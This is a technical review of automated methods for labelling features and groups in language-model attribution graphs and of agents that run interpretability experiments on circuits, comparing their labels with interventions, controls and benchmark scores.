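*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) automates the whole process, mainly for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. It uses the model's own MLP neurons as features, so it doesn't need a transcoder to stand in for the model. The influences it computes are still estimates, because it treats attention patterns and other nonlinear steps as fixed when computing gradients.

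The method begins by selecting neurons. A neuron with activation m has the attribution score

$$\alpha = m \cdot \frac{\partial T}{\partial m}$$

where T is the sum of the logits of the five most likely next tokens. If m is 2 and T rises by 0.3 for each unit of m, the score is 0.6. The method keeps neurons that score above 0.5% of T, so with T at 80 the cutoff would be 0.4 and this neuron would stay in.

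Each remaining neuron then gets an input profile and an output profile:

$$a_i = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial x_i} \qquad\qquad c_j = m \cdot \frac{\partial y_j}{\partial m}$$

Here x_i is the vector for input token i, and y_j is the logit of candidate answer j. The input profile shows which words in the prompt the neuron's activation depends on, and the output profile shows which answers' logits the neuron raises or lowers. For the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", a neuron that retrieves the state might have an input profile concentrated on "Dallas" and an output profile that is highest for "Texas" and "Austin".

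Researchers more often label a feature from the texts that activate it most and the tokens that its output vector directly promotes. Both kinds of evidence concern the position where the feature is active. Arora and colleagues found this too narrow, because the eight preceding tokens explain a neuron's activation well only in the first three layers.

To group the neurons, the method compares their profiles in pairs. It computes the cosine similarity of the two input profiles and of the two output profiles, replaces negative values with zero, and takes the harmonic mean:

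$$s = \frac{2ab}{a+b}$$

Two neurons whose inputs and outputs both match at 0.9 get a score of 0.9. If the inputs match at 0.9 but the outputs only at 0.1, the score is 0.18, whereas an ordinary average would give 0.5. If the outputs point in opposite directions, the score is 0. This matters because neurons that respond to the same word often push the answer in opposite directions, and a group containing both kinds would have no clear effect to describe. The method averages the scores over all prompts in which both neurons appear and passes them to a standard clustering algorithm. With 64 groups, almost no pairs within a group had entirely opposite outputs, compared with 10.3% for k-means, a simpler algorithm. The researchers choose the number of groups by hand, so they partly decide how finely a graph divides the computation.

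### Simulation scores

A language model then describes each group's average profiles. It is given prompts with the most influential tokens marked for the input profile, and candidate answers with scores from −10 to 10 for the output profile. A second model, the simulator, receives only the description and the prompts, and predicts the scores. The simulation score is the correlation between the predicted and measured values.

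Arora and colleagues compared descriptions by an expert and by a language model for eight groups that researchers had assembled by hand for the Dallas question:

| Descriptions of | Expert | Language model, best of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 0.779 | 0.774 |
| Outputs | 0.648 | 0.812 |

They conclude that the model is about as good as the expert on inputs and far better on outputs. However, the model's entry is the best of 20 descriptions, chosen using the same simulator used to score it. If the 20 descriptions were equally good and their scores varied only by chance, with a standard deviation of 0.05, the best would still score about 0.09 above their average. The expert's descriptions apparently were not selected this way. Choosing the best candidate is a reasonable way to get a good description, but a fair comparison would score the winner again on new prompts.

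The gap on outputs may also arise because Claude Haiku 4.5 both writes the output descriptions and simulates the scores from them, and it may be better at using its own phrasing than the expert's. The averages also hide large differences between groups. For the inputs of the "say Austin" group, the expert scored 0.665 and the model 0.437.

A description with a good score can still contain nonsense, because the correlation depends on the numbers the simulator predicts, not on whether every word is true. In the full run on state capitals, the input description chosen for the group "Dallas Texas" lists "hard drinks" and "visited" as examples of locations.

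Claude Opus 4.6 condenses the two descriptions of each group into a label of one to three words for the finished graph, but the label itself has no simulation score. The appendix of *ADAG* lists the groups for the capitals task twice, with different labels. Group 8 is "not[factual city answers]" in one list and "not[Phoenix Arizona]" in the other, where "not" marks a group that suppresses something. Group 36 is either "Los Angeles California" or "state tokens". An explanation based on one list would therefore make different claims about the same neurons than an explanation based on the other.

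### Silencing a labelled group

To test the groups causally, Arora and colleagues set all the neurons in one group to zero and ran the model again. On the Dallas question, Llama normally gives "Austin" a probability of 96.5%:

| Group silenced | Probability of "Austin" | Other effects |
|---|---|---|
| none | 96.5% | |
| Dallas Texas | 52.7% | "Oklahoma" rises to 22.1%, "Atlanta" to 11.8% |
| capital city first token | below 1% | "Texas" becomes the answer, at 93.4% |
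| not[southern capitals] | 98.4% | |
| Oklahoma Tulsa | 96.5% | |

The first three groups have the effects expected from their labels. The model is uncertain which state the question is about when the Dallas group is removed, and it names the state instead of its capital without the group for capitals.

A simulation score shows only that a description captures a regular pattern in the profiles, so it could not have revealed any of this. A group can have a perfectly regular profile and contribute almost nothing to the answer, as "Oklahoma Tulsa" does here. The profiles are also gradient estimates, so a description that predicts them well can reproduce their errors. Only the intervention shows whether the running model depends on the group, and in which direction.

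Some labels fail this test. On the question whose right answer is Atlanta, the model tends to answer "Georgia", and "Atlanta" gets about 34% when the researchers silence a group that has no visible effect. The label "not[direct capital answers]" implies that silencing that group should raise "Atlanta", but "Atlanta" drops to 15.9% and "Georgia" rises to 80.9%. The short label omits a detail found in the longer description, which is that the group suppresses state names as well as capitals. "Georgia" can therefore gain more than "Atlanta" when the suppression stops.

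In a larger model, Qwen3 32B, silencing the group labelled "Sacramento S-capitals" cuts the probability of "Austin" from nearly 100% to 1.0%, even though the label sounds irrelevant to Texas. Arora and colleagues themselves describe the group as a broad one for capitals, which fits the result much better than the label does.

The mismatch is more serious in their safety example, a prompt that sometimes gets Llama to give dangerous advice about medication. They silenced or doubled each of 20 groups and had another model judge 50 responses:

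| Group | Harmful when silenced | Harmful when doubled |
|---|---|---|
| no change to the model | 28% | 28% |
| pills safety redirect | 88% | 20% |
| medication safety deflection | 0% | 38% |
| safety refusal trigger | 28% | 66% |

The label "pills safety redirect" is accurate. The other two labels suggest that the groups protect the user, but silencing "medication safety deflection" eliminated the harmful answers, and doubling "safety refusal trigger" more than doubled them. Correlation would not have exposed the error in the "medication safety deflection" label. Across variants of the prompt, a stronger influence from that group went with fewer harmful answers (r = −0.57), as one would expect of a protective mechanism. An auditor who relied on the label and the correlation might strengthen the group to make the model safer, and would probably make it less safe.

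### Labels assigned by rules

*Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) assigns labels by fixed rules. It uses Gemma-2-2B and a cross-layer transcoder. For each original prompt, a language model writes four or five probe prompts with similar wording but different content, such as "The capital city of Texas is Austin". Birardi and Paulo then record where each feature is active.

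The probes can separate roles that look the same on the original prompt. For example, one feature in the Dallas graph peaks on the word "is", which could mean either that it detects that word or that it prepares the word "capital". On the probes it also peaks on "the" and "as", and all three words come shortly before "capital". It therefore prepares the word "capital", and the rules name it "Say (capital)".

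The program checks four rules in order and applies the first that fits:

| Role | Main condition |
|---|---|
| Dictionary | the feature peaks on the same token in at least 80% of probes, with no other peak token |
| Say X | the feature peaks almost only on function words such as "is", and sits in layer 7 or later |
| Relationship | its activity is spread over much of the prompt |
| Concept | it mostly peaks on content words, or sits in one of the earliest layers |

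Features with the same role and name form a group. In the Dallas graph, the program sorted 458 of 1,182 features into eight groups, including "Texas" and "Say (Austin)". Readers can check a label by looking up the threshold that produced it. The thresholds came from the researchers' pilot work, and moving one by 10% changed the role of at most 1.5% of features. However, the rules use a list of 87 English function words, and they produced incoherent results on a French prompt until the researchers added French function words.

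### Testing labels by swapping entities

The stronger part of the work is its test of the labels. If the groups labelled "Texas" and "Austin" represent those concepts, replacing them with the groups for another state should make the model name that state's capital. Birardi and Paulo suppressed the groups for the original entity and amplified those for the new one, by default to 20 times their usual contribution. They report 44,596 interventions, but the conference abstract, *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, reports 45,596.

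They also ran two controls. One replaced the labelled features with random ones from outside the relevant groups, in the same number and the same layers. The other used the features with the most influence in the graph, ignoring labels, until their total influence matched that of the labelled set. The table shows how often the new answer appeared:

| Task | Labelled, default | Labelled, best setting | Random, best setting | Most influential |
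|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of a US state | 31.4% | 72.8% | 0.7% | 4.2% |
| Author of a book | 6.7% | 77.8% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| Founder of a company | 23.5% | 41.7% | 7.6% | 1.1% |
| First name of a painter | 4.4% | 18.9% | 1.1% | 7.1% |

The "best setting" figures count a pair of entities as a success if any of seven combinations of groups works at any of several strengths. They show that a successful intervention exists, but not that one could have predicted it from the labels. Using the same intervention for every pair works less often. Swapping the state and capital groups but not the city group worked for 43.6% of pairs of states at the default strength.

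The random control had fewer attempts, because random features have no labelled subsets to choose from. Its figure for states is also lower than the 4.6% the paper gives elsewhere for single random sets without any tuning. This is odd, because taking the best of several attempts cannot lower a success rate. Both figures are still far below the rate for labelled groups.

A smaller experiment addresses the worry about extra attempts. It kept Dallas as the target and used each of the 49 other states as the source. The automatic groups for Dallas succeeded for 40 states, and groups labelled by a person succeeded for 38. When Birardi and Paulo shuffled the labels on the human-chosen features and repeated the search, it succeeded for none. Only the labels had changed, so they must have carried real information about which features to combine. The human groups used about 4 amplified features per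 attempt, compared with 97 for the automatic groups, which suggests that many features in the automatic groups are unnecessary.

### What the failed swaps show

The evidence for painters is weak. The labelled groups did not beat the most influential features by a statistically significant margin, and one of the successes is doubtful because the original painter's name still dominated the output. The scoring rule is lenient because a swap counts as successful if any substantial word of the new answer appears in the continuation.

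Other failures show that some labels are too broad. After a swap from Vermont to Kansas, the model wrote "Kansas is Hutchinson", naming a city in Kansas instead of the capital, Topeka. Birardi and Paulo infer that the features grouped under "Kansas" represent cities in Kansas generally. After a swap from Windows to Oculus, the model should have named Oculus's founder, Palmer Luckey, but it produced "Rift", the company's headset. The group labelled as the company therefore seems to represent the product.

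Adding correctly labelled groups to a swap can also make it less likely to work. For books, swapping the title and author groups worked for 66.7% of pairs, but adding the character group reduced this to 5.6%. The character features reflect what the model has read, and the prompt still contains the old name. Each label may describe its own features correctly, but a writer couldn't learn from the labels that these groups interfere with each other.

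The controls also show that the disappearance of an answer is weak evidence for a label. Random features removed the original state capital in 83.4% of swaps, nearly as often as the labelled features (92.8%). For books, random features removed the original answer more often than the labelled ones, in 88.1% of swaps compared with 64.4%. Almost any sufficiently large disturbance can remove an answer, but producing a specific new one requires features that represent it. The silencing evidence in *ADAG* is therefore weaker, because the paper has no random control of matching size. Silencing most other groups left "Austin" almost unchanged, which is some reassurance, though those groups may have been smaller or less active.

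### A language model that sorts descriptions

The simplest of the new methods uses a language model for the whole job. In the pipeline by Patel and colleagues, GPT-5 mini describes each feature from five texts that activate it and from the tokens it promotes or suppresses. It then proposes named groups based on the descriptions of the 50 most influential features, assigns the remaining features in batches, and finally merges or drops groups. This costs about 5 cents for a small graph and 60 cents for a large one.

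The researchers tested it on 100 questions like the one about Dallas, half with a US state as the intermediate step and half with a country. The pipeline produced a group for the intermediate step in 97 cases. In two of the other three, it missed relevant features that were in the graph, and in the third the graph contained none. Suppressing the groups it found made the right answer less likely, and doubling them made it more likely. This supports the claim that the groups matter to the answer, but testing whether they carry the particular state or country would require swapping in another one.

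They also compared the groups with human ones on 15 graphs. A model read the description of a group and had to pick its one member from ten feature descriptions. It succeeded for 66.6% of the human groups and 83.1% of the automatic ones when the pipeline grouped the top 100 features. This test favours the pipeline because it forms its groups from the feature descriptions. A person may group features that do the same job in one prompt, even if their general descriptions differ. When the model had to recognise texts that activate a group's features, the scores were almost equal, at 81.8% for the human groups and 82.1% for the automatic ones.

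A more basic concern is that the instructions to GPT-5 mini could make it discard evidence that a faithful explanation needs. They ask it to "Produce a cohesive attribution graph that highlights the main intent" of the prompt. GPT-5 mini sees the prompt and the three most likely answers, leaves out features that seem isolated, and drops groups with no clear connection to the expected reasoning. This makes graphs easier to read, but it also removes the evidence that might show the studied model doing something unexpected, such as relying on an irrelevant cue to reach a strange answer.

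Patel and colleagues also acknowledge that the pipeline does not account for each feature's layer or position, or for how features influence each other, and that its labels for arithmetic were too coarse to capture the known structure.

### Descriptions from a feature's circuit context

Labelling a feature is hard partly because the texts that activate it show where it is active, but not what caused the activation. *Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with a method called CircuitLens. For each text, CircuitLens traces the feature's activation back through the attention heads to the earlier tokens that contributed most, and hides the rest of the text. It can also trace forward to the words that the feature helped the model generate. It then groups texts that involve the same heads and earlier features, and GPT-4o-mini describes each group and combines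 the descriptions.

One feature in layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B is active on names and nouns that have no obvious connection. The traced tokens include "the", "this" and "former", which shows that the feature responds to things the text has already mentioned. Another feature, in layer 21, is active on the word "on" and some verbs. It mainly helps produce phrases such as "the basis of" and "based on", which is not apparent from the activating words alone.

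These descriptions are often clearer. One test measured, on a scale from 0 to 1, how well a model can write new activating texts from a description. The best version of CircuitLens scored 0.56 in layer 21, compared with 0.39 for a standard method that used the same data. Golimblevskaia and colleagues also strengthened or weakened single features and measured whether the output moved towards the described concept, but no method in the paper scored above 0.05 on this causal test in any layer.

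They suggest that similar concepts are spread over many transcoder features, so changing one rarely has much effect, and that intervening on whole circuits may make more sense. If so, a score near zero is weak evidence of whether a description is right. But with such a score, a sentence such as "this feature makes the model write 'based on'" has hardly any causal support at the level of single features, however clear the description is.

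### Rules and language models compared

The methods used different models, tasks and tests, so their results do not form a ranking:

| Method | Source of the labels | Intervention | Random control of matching size |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADAG | language models, from input and output profiles | silence or double a group | no |
| Probe prompting | rules, from responses to probes | replace one entity's groups with another's | yes |
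| GPT-5 mini pipeline | language model, from feature descriptions | suppress or double the intermediate step | none reported |
| CircuitLens | language model, from circuit context | change a single feature | not comparable |

The rule-based labels currently have the best causal support, but this is mainly because Birardi and Paulo ran the most demanding test. Nobody has yet run the same swaps with groups labelled by a language model. This would be straightforward, since the test does not depend on how the groups were made.

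WeightLens, a companion to CircuitLens, allows a more direct comparison. It derives descriptions from the weights of the model and its transcoders, then checks them by running the model. Golimblevskaia and colleagues evaluated these descriptions before and after GPT-4o-mini rewrote them. In four layers, the causal scores were 0.00, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.04 before rewriting and 0.01, 0.02, 0.00 and 0.03 after. These scores are all too low to show whether rewriting made the descriptions better or worse.

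Regardless of these scores, rules have the advantage of producing narrow labels, such as "Say (Austin)", that translate directly into a prediction about a swap. The model-written label "Cautious medical hedging", for the medication prompt, leaves more room for interpretation. But none of the four roles in probe prompting covers suppression, so the rules could not label a group like "not[southern capitals]" by its function. Language models can describe such groups, but they sometimes get the direction of the effect wrong.

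### From labels to an account of the whole

Suppose every label in a graph is right. The story that connects them can still be false. Consider an invented graph for the Dallas question with three groups: "Dallas" responds to the city, "Texas" is active when the state is relevant, and "say Austin" raises the answer. A writer would naturally conclude that the model goes from the city to the state and then to the capital. But the same labels would fit a model that has memorised a direct link from Dallas to Austin and activates "Texas" as a by-product. Interventions can tell the two apart:

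| Intervention | "Austin" if the model goes through Texas | "Austin" if it uses the direct link |
|---|---|---|
| none | 95% | 95% |
| silence "Dallas" | 5% | 5% |
| silence "Texas" | 5% | 95% |
| silence "Dallas" but hold "Texas" at its normal value | 95% | 5% |

Silencing "Dallas" has a large effect and confirms the label, but it doesn't help here. The last two rows test the connection between the groups, which is what "then" refers to in the explanation. A real model might use both routes, in which case the results would fall somewhere in between.

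The published evidence supports the two-step explanation for state capitals, but less completely than the labels suggest. *ADAG* puts the city and the state into a single group, "Dallas Texas", so silencing it cannot show that one leads to the other. The swaps provide direct evidence that information about the state can determine the capital. When Birardi and Paulo replaced only the state groups, the model named the new state's capital for 24.1% of pairs. This does not establish how much the model relies on that information when it answers normally, particularly since the intervention amplified the features far beyond their usual strength.

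An explanation built from labels also omits any part of the graph that has no label. In the Dallas graph, only 53% of the estimated influence from the prompt to the answer passes through the eight automatic groups, and 30% through the five human ones.

For 18 + 24, Arora and colleagues labelled more than 50 active groups, one of them "sums near 42". The model still preferred 42 whichever single group they silenced or doubled. Silencing "sums near 42" left the answer at 93.8%, about the same as when they silenced most of the other groups one at a time. The label fits the sums on which the group is active, but it would be wrong to conclude that this group alone supplies the answer. The model evidently combines many overlapping signals, and the labels do not explain how.

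An accurate label is not enough to show that a model is planning, though planning is an especially tempting interpretation. Patel and colleagues ran their pipeline on 1,000 prompts from Wikipedia and highlighted one about a highway that "begins to follow the North", which Gemma continued with "Fork". The graph contained groups related to rivers, although the prompt does not mention water, and the model went on to write "Fork of the Flathead River". Patel and colleagues suggest that the model was planning ahead. The river features might instead reflect an association with roads that follow something, and only make "Fork" more likely as the next word. The label "rivers" would be accurate in either case. Suppressing the group at this point would show whether "Fork" depends on it. Testing for planning would also require keeping "Fork" in place while the group is suppressed, and checking whether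 the model still names a river.

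## Agents that run experiments before they explain

A language model that labels a graph can use only the results it receives. If those results fit two explanations, as with the river features in the highway prompt, it can only pick one. An agent is a language model that can also call tools and run code, so it could suppress those features, see what the model being studied writes next and revise its label. Several research groups have built agents that run such experiments on circuits, but someone who reads only the final text may not be able to tell whether a test succeeded.

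### How HyVE works through a circuit

*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* presents HyVE (Hypothesize, Validate, Explain), an agent that explains a given circuit one component at a time. One of its test cases is a two-layer transformer that outputs the fraction of letters so far that are "x", a task Miller and colleagues also used. For "c x a", the outputs are 0, 1/2 and 1/3. The circuit consists of an MLP layer and an attention head.

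HyVE starts with observation. Running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, it wrote code to compare the MLP's output for different letters. The output vector for "x" was about 2.65 away from those for other letters, which differed from each other by at most 0.07. HyVE then proposed that the MLP detects whether the current letter is "x". To test this, it replaced the MLP's output at an "x" with its output at another letter, then did the reverse. Both patches changed the model's answer almost as if the letter itself had changed (normalised effects of 0.97 and 0.99).

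If an experiment contradicts the hypothesis, HyVE proposes another, up to three per component. Its instructions are to treat an ambiguous result as a refutation. If all three hypotheses fail, HyVE keeps the last one as a tentative explanation. At the end, it writes one sentence about each component and describes the task as a whole. But the template for this write-up has a single slot, headed "Validated hypotheses", so the final text apparently doesn't distinguish hypotheses that failed their tests from the others.

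### Circuits with known roles

The true circuits of ordinary language models are unknown, so researchers build models whose circuits are known in advance. *Tracr* (2023) introduced a compiler that turns a short, readable program into the weights of a transformer, so each part has a known role. Compiled weights differ from those of trained models, so *InterpBench* (2024) trains transformers to match the compiled ones internally. Training continues until the model passes two tests on every validation example. Patching a component in the circuit must have the same effect as changing the matching variable in the program, and patching anything outside the circuit must leave the output unchanged.

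The HyVE researchers added written descriptions to 84 of these circuits, with 163 components in total, and called the result AgenticInterpBench. They left out the two versions of the indirect object identification (IOI) circuit because a language model might know the answers already. Each component also has one of five tags:

| Tag | Type of component | What it does | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mapper | MLP | transforms each position separately | 72 |
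| Combiner | MLP | merges two or more signals | 33 |
| Indicator | MLP | detects a property of one token | 15 |
| Aggregator | attention head | summarises several positions, for example by counting | 32 |
| Router | attention head | moves content from one position to another | 11 |

HyVE was run with four language models. Two judges, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, gave each description no, half or full marks, and the lower of the two marks counted. The judges agreed well with human raters on a smaller sample.

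| Language model | Tag accuracy | Description quality | Same, without validation | Task accuracy | Same, without validation | Code that ran |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.93 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.62 |

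The tag scores are less impressive than they look, because a program that called every MLP a mapper and every attention head an aggregator would be right for 104 of the 163 components (64%) without running the model. Qwen's score of 67% is only about three percentage points higher.

Task accuracy has a different weakness, because an agent can name the task correctly and still misunderstand every component. HyVE sees five input-output examples and is instructed to trust them over the mechanism it has found if the two conflict. Of the three measures, description quality is the closest to explanation faithfulness, and no model scored above 0.59 on it.

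### Why validation is the weak step

The researchers examined each stage separately and concluded that validation is the main obstacle. For 17 components, one researcher rated from 0 to 2 how well the hypothesis followed from the agent's own observation. GPT-5.4, Sonnet and Gemini each averaged 1.94. Qwen averaged 1.41, often losing points for adding details it had not observed.

Ratings were lower for the next step, in which two people judged whether the planned experiment would test the hypothesis. GPT-5.4 scored 1.71, Gemini 1.41, Sonnet 1.24 and Qwen 0.71. GPT-5.4 then failed to carry out many of its good plans because nearly half of its code crashed. Typical mistakes were arrays of the wrong shape and positions that were off by one because the agent did not count the extra token at the start of the input. Sonnet's code nearly always ran, but its experiments tested less of what it claimed.

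A weak test can miss an error in an explanation, as the attention head in the "x" circuit shows. The head attends equally to every position so far and averages the MLP's signals, which for "c x a" gives exactly 1/3. It was wrongly described as computing this running fraction by attending preferentially to the letter "x", which would make the average too high. One plan for testing the head was to ablate it and measure how the output changed. Ablation would damage the output whichever description was correct, so a positive result could not reveal the mistake, whereas inspecting the attention weights would have revealed it.

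I would put less weight on the exact ratings than on the pattern.

The sample was small, and the two raters agreed only modestly on the plans (a kappa of 0.37, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The first rating also doesn't measure whether the observation was useful. A vague observation can fully support a vague hypothesis, so a well-grounded first guess may still be wrong.

The experiment without validation shows that the tests rarely corrected such guesses. Skipping the tests lowered description quality by 0.01 for GPT-5.4 and Qwen, 0.06 for Gemini and 0.07 for Sonnet, so most of the correct descriptions were therefore correct before any testing. The tests still matter when there is no answer key, because without them nobody can tell which descriptions are correct.

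An agent left to organise its own work may not test anything. Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, also ran on Sonnet 4.6 and was given 31 of the circuits. It intervened on the model in only 15 cases. In 12 it relied on observation alone, and in 4 it worked out the task from the examples without loading the model. Its task accuracy across the 31 circuits was 0.767, the same as HyVE's, but its tags and descriptions were worse.

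Code that runs can also test the wrong thing. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) describes a natural way to write a head ablation that is wrong but produces no error message. An attention layer computes each head's output separately, then mixes the outputs with one matrix. If the code zeroes a slice of the layer's output after the mixing, it removes part of every head's contribution instead of one whole head. On a copying task, the effects measured this way had almost no correlation with the correct ones (r = 0.057), and the two top-five lists of important heads did not overlap. This faulty ablation would still be counted as a success in the "code that ran" column. HyVE gives its agents ready-made functions for ablation and patching, which should reduce this risk, but the agents are free to write their own.

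### An arithmetic circuit in Llama-3-8B

The researchers also tried HyVE on a naturally trained model. Mamidanna and colleagues (2025) had found a circuit that Llama-3-8B uses for sums such as A + B + C. The HyVE researchers chose ten components and worked out their roles through their own interventions on 99 prompts. Three people then rated the agents' descriptions:

| Language model | Correct | Partly correct | Wrong |
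|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 2 | 7 |

Gemini had written the best descriptions on the benchmark by a narrow margin, and here it got one right. The new circuit contains several components, identified with the logit lens, that look important but are not. The logit lens converts a component's output into token scores as if it were the model's final vector. For the MLP in layer 31, the right answer was among the top five tokens on 57% of prompts. But the separate numbers and their partial sums scored nearly as high, and ablating this MLP reduced the model's accuracy only from 100% to 99%. Gemini often treated logit-lens results like these as proof of a causal role.

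The benchmark's circuits have about two components on average, and InterpBench's training penalises any contribution from outside the circuit, which leaves little redundancy. A good score on the benchmark is therefore weak evidence that an agent can handle the redundancy of a real model.

Sonnet's work on head 16.1 is an example of the loop succeeding. The head attends mostly to the third number, so Sonnet first proposed that it was a main carrier of that number. Ablating it changed nothing, which refuted the hypothesis. Sonnet then proposed that it was a backup and ablated it together with heads 15.3 and 15.31, which also carry the third number. Accuracy fell further than when only those two were ablated. In the researchers' own measurements, accuracy was 41% without those two heads and 12% without all three. A language model given only a table of single-head effects could not have discovered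 the backup role.

### Six published circuits

Another way to evaluate an agent is to see whether it reaches the same conclusions as human experts. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* tried this on six published circuits, including the IOI circuits of GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M. The other four complete a range of years, form acronyms, recall the colour of an object and track which object is in which box. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.1, could use activation patching, attention patterns and the logit lens, and made about 14 tool calls per component. For comparison, a one-shot system had the same language model write an explanation from a fixed set of results. GPT-5 then matched each explanation to one of the published descriptions.

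Overall, the agent did no better than the one-shot prompt. Both often agreed with the experts, and neither did so consistently.

This result is weaker evidence about the value of experiments than it seems, because the matching test was easy. For example, the published account of the circuit for ranges of years has only two groups, one of four MLPs and one of eight attention heads, so the type of component is enough to pick the right description.

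Matching explanations to published labels can also hide errors. The agent correctly reports that head 9.9 in GPT-2 small attends to the recipient's name and promotes it. It had tested other verbs, a third person, and companies in place of people, none of which the one-shot system could do. But the agent also concludes that the head encodes structural information and not the identity of a name, which is hard to reconcile with its own finding that the head promotes the particular name it attends to. It adds, without evidence, that the head's specialisation "makes evolutionary sense". A judge who only has to choose the closest published label could still choose "name mover" despite these problems.

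The published labels are not always a reliable standard either. Earlier researchers had called head 2.6 in Pythia-160M a previous-token head, but the agent's experiments did not consistently show that pattern. *Pitfalls* checked 150 passages of ordinary text and found that the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. The head may follow the pattern more closely on IOI prompts, which the earlier researchers used to label it, but calling it a "previous-token head" without that condition would mislead a reader.

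The larger problem is in the circuit for tracking objects in boxes, where experts labelled 40 heads "value fetchers", which are supposed to attend to the right object and copy it. Across 500 examples, 28 of the 40 attended most strongly to the right object less than half the time, and head 14.13 did so 2% of the time. Head 24.5's output most strongly favoured a wrong object in 66% of cases. An agent that described these heads accurately would lose marks for disagreeing with the label.

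### Reciting a circuit from memory

The researchers also asked Claude Opus 4.1 what it knew about the IOI circuit, without letting it run experiments or access the web. It named the paper by Wang and colleagues and listed heads by layer and number. It got all three name movers and all four S-inhibition heads right, but wrongly added two heads to the duplicate-token class.

This knowledge is hard to spot in an agent's work. Claude did not mention recognising the task during the analysis, and most of its explanations avoided the paper's terminology. They also contained mistakes, so imperfect answers do not show that a model is working from the data. For the circuit that tracks objects in boxes, Claude said it did not know the published findings, but it guessed a procedure much like the paper's.

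To find out whether Claude was using the experimental results at all, the researchers scrambled them by degrees:

$$\text{result shown} = (1-\alpha) \cdot \text{original} + \alpha \cdot \text{shuffled}$$

α sets how much the results are shuffled, from not at all at 0 to entirely at 1. For both the agent and the one-shot system, accuracy on the IOI circuit barely changed until α reached about 0.7, then fell sharply. The prompt gave the number of the head under analysis, so Claude could have ignored the data and recited the head's role from memory. Since shuffling the data lowered accuracy, memory alone cannot account for Claude's performance.

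The flat part of the curve is harder to interpret. Suppose the logit lens gives "Mary" a score of 0.9. With α at 0.6, "Mary" keeps 0.36 and a random token receives 0.54, so the random token ranks higher on a single prompt. Over ten prompts, the random token keeps changing while the right name stays near the top, so a model could still recover the pattern from the data, but it could equally be filling the gaps from memory. A sharper test would be to label one head's real results with another head's number and see which head the model describes.

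When a language model is used to explain a famous circuit, the simplest precaution against recall from memory is to ask the same model for an explanation without the results, and credit the method only with the improvement from adding them. This baseline would be useful in comparisons such as Mahale's, which rely on the IOI circuit. Without it, the scoring can favour recalled answers over measured ones, since a model that recites "previous-token head" for head 2.6 gets full marks and one that reports the 42% does not.

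New circuits avoid the problem for a while. The paper on Llama's arithmetic appeared after the training cutoffs that developers reported for HyVE's commercial models, so those models probably weren't trained on it, though their successors may have been.

### Testing groups by swapping heads

The *Pitfalls* researchers also proposed a test that needs no published answers. An agent's final step is to group heads that do the same job. If two heads really do the same job, exchanging their weights should hardly affect the model. The researchers exchanged the weights that determine where each head attends (the query and key weights, KQ) and, separately, the weights that determine what it writes (the value and output weights, OV). They defined the distance between two heads as

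$$\text{dist}(h_1, h_2) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\sqrt{\text{JSD}_{KQ}} + \sqrt{\text{JSD}_{OV}}\right)$$

where JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how much the exchange changed the model's probabilities for the next token. It is 0 if nothing changed.

The silhouette score then shows whether heads are closer to their own group than to others. If a is a head's average distance to the rest of its group and b is its average distance to the nearest other group, its score is

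$$s = \frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

A head with a = 0.2 and b = 0.3 scores 0.33. A negative score means that the head is closer to another group. These are the averages for five of the circuits:

| Circuit | Random groups | Published groups | Agent, mean | Agent, best run | One-shot, mean | One-shot, best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.12 | −0.08 | 0.21 |
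| IOI, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.09 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Objects in boxes | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 | −0.09 | −0.08 |

Both systems grouped heads better than chance but usually worse than the experts, and their results varied widely between runs. Groupings that agreed more with the published ones tended to score higher. The rank correlation between agreement and score was 0.74 for IOI in GPT-2 small and between 0.32 and 0.51 for three other circuits, but only 0.03 for IOI in Pythia.

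Even the experts' groups score at most 0.21 out of 1. The heads in each group may be less alike than their label implies, or swapping heads may be a poor test of similarity. A head's weights are adapted to its layer, so moving them to another layer could break them even if both heads have the same role. Swapping two heads that contribute nothing on these prompts also changes nothing, so they look alike whatever they do elsewhere.

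The test's main limitation for written explanations is that it doesn't check the descriptions. An agent could put the three name movers in one group, describe them as heads that detect punctuation, and get a perfect score for that group if the heads were interchangeable. The test can support the claim that these heads do the same job, but the description of that job needs a separate test. The researchers present the test only as a proof of concept.

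### Agents in late 2026

Newer language models have not closed the gap between finding a plausible component and showing what it does. In *SAEScientist-Bench*, Tan, He and colleagues (2026) gave ten agents a concept, such as Portuguese text or cats, and asked them to find the feature that best matched it among 131,072 in Gemma-2-9B-IT. The features came from a sparse autoencoder, which resembles a transcoder but reconstructs a layer's activations instead of predicting an MLP's output. The agents wrote their own test sentences and measured which features responded.

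The best agent scored 92.91 out of 100 for choosing features that respond to the concept and not to similar texts, close to the 98.92 for features chosen by experts. On steering, which measures how far strengthening the feature makes the model express the concept, the best agent score was 31.47, compared with 57.75 for the experts' features. The agents could measure activations during their search but had no tool for steering, while some of the experts' features came from a public collection of steering presets. The researchers describe the gap as a lag in causal validation, but it mainly shows that a feature can track a concept without much influence on what the model writes.

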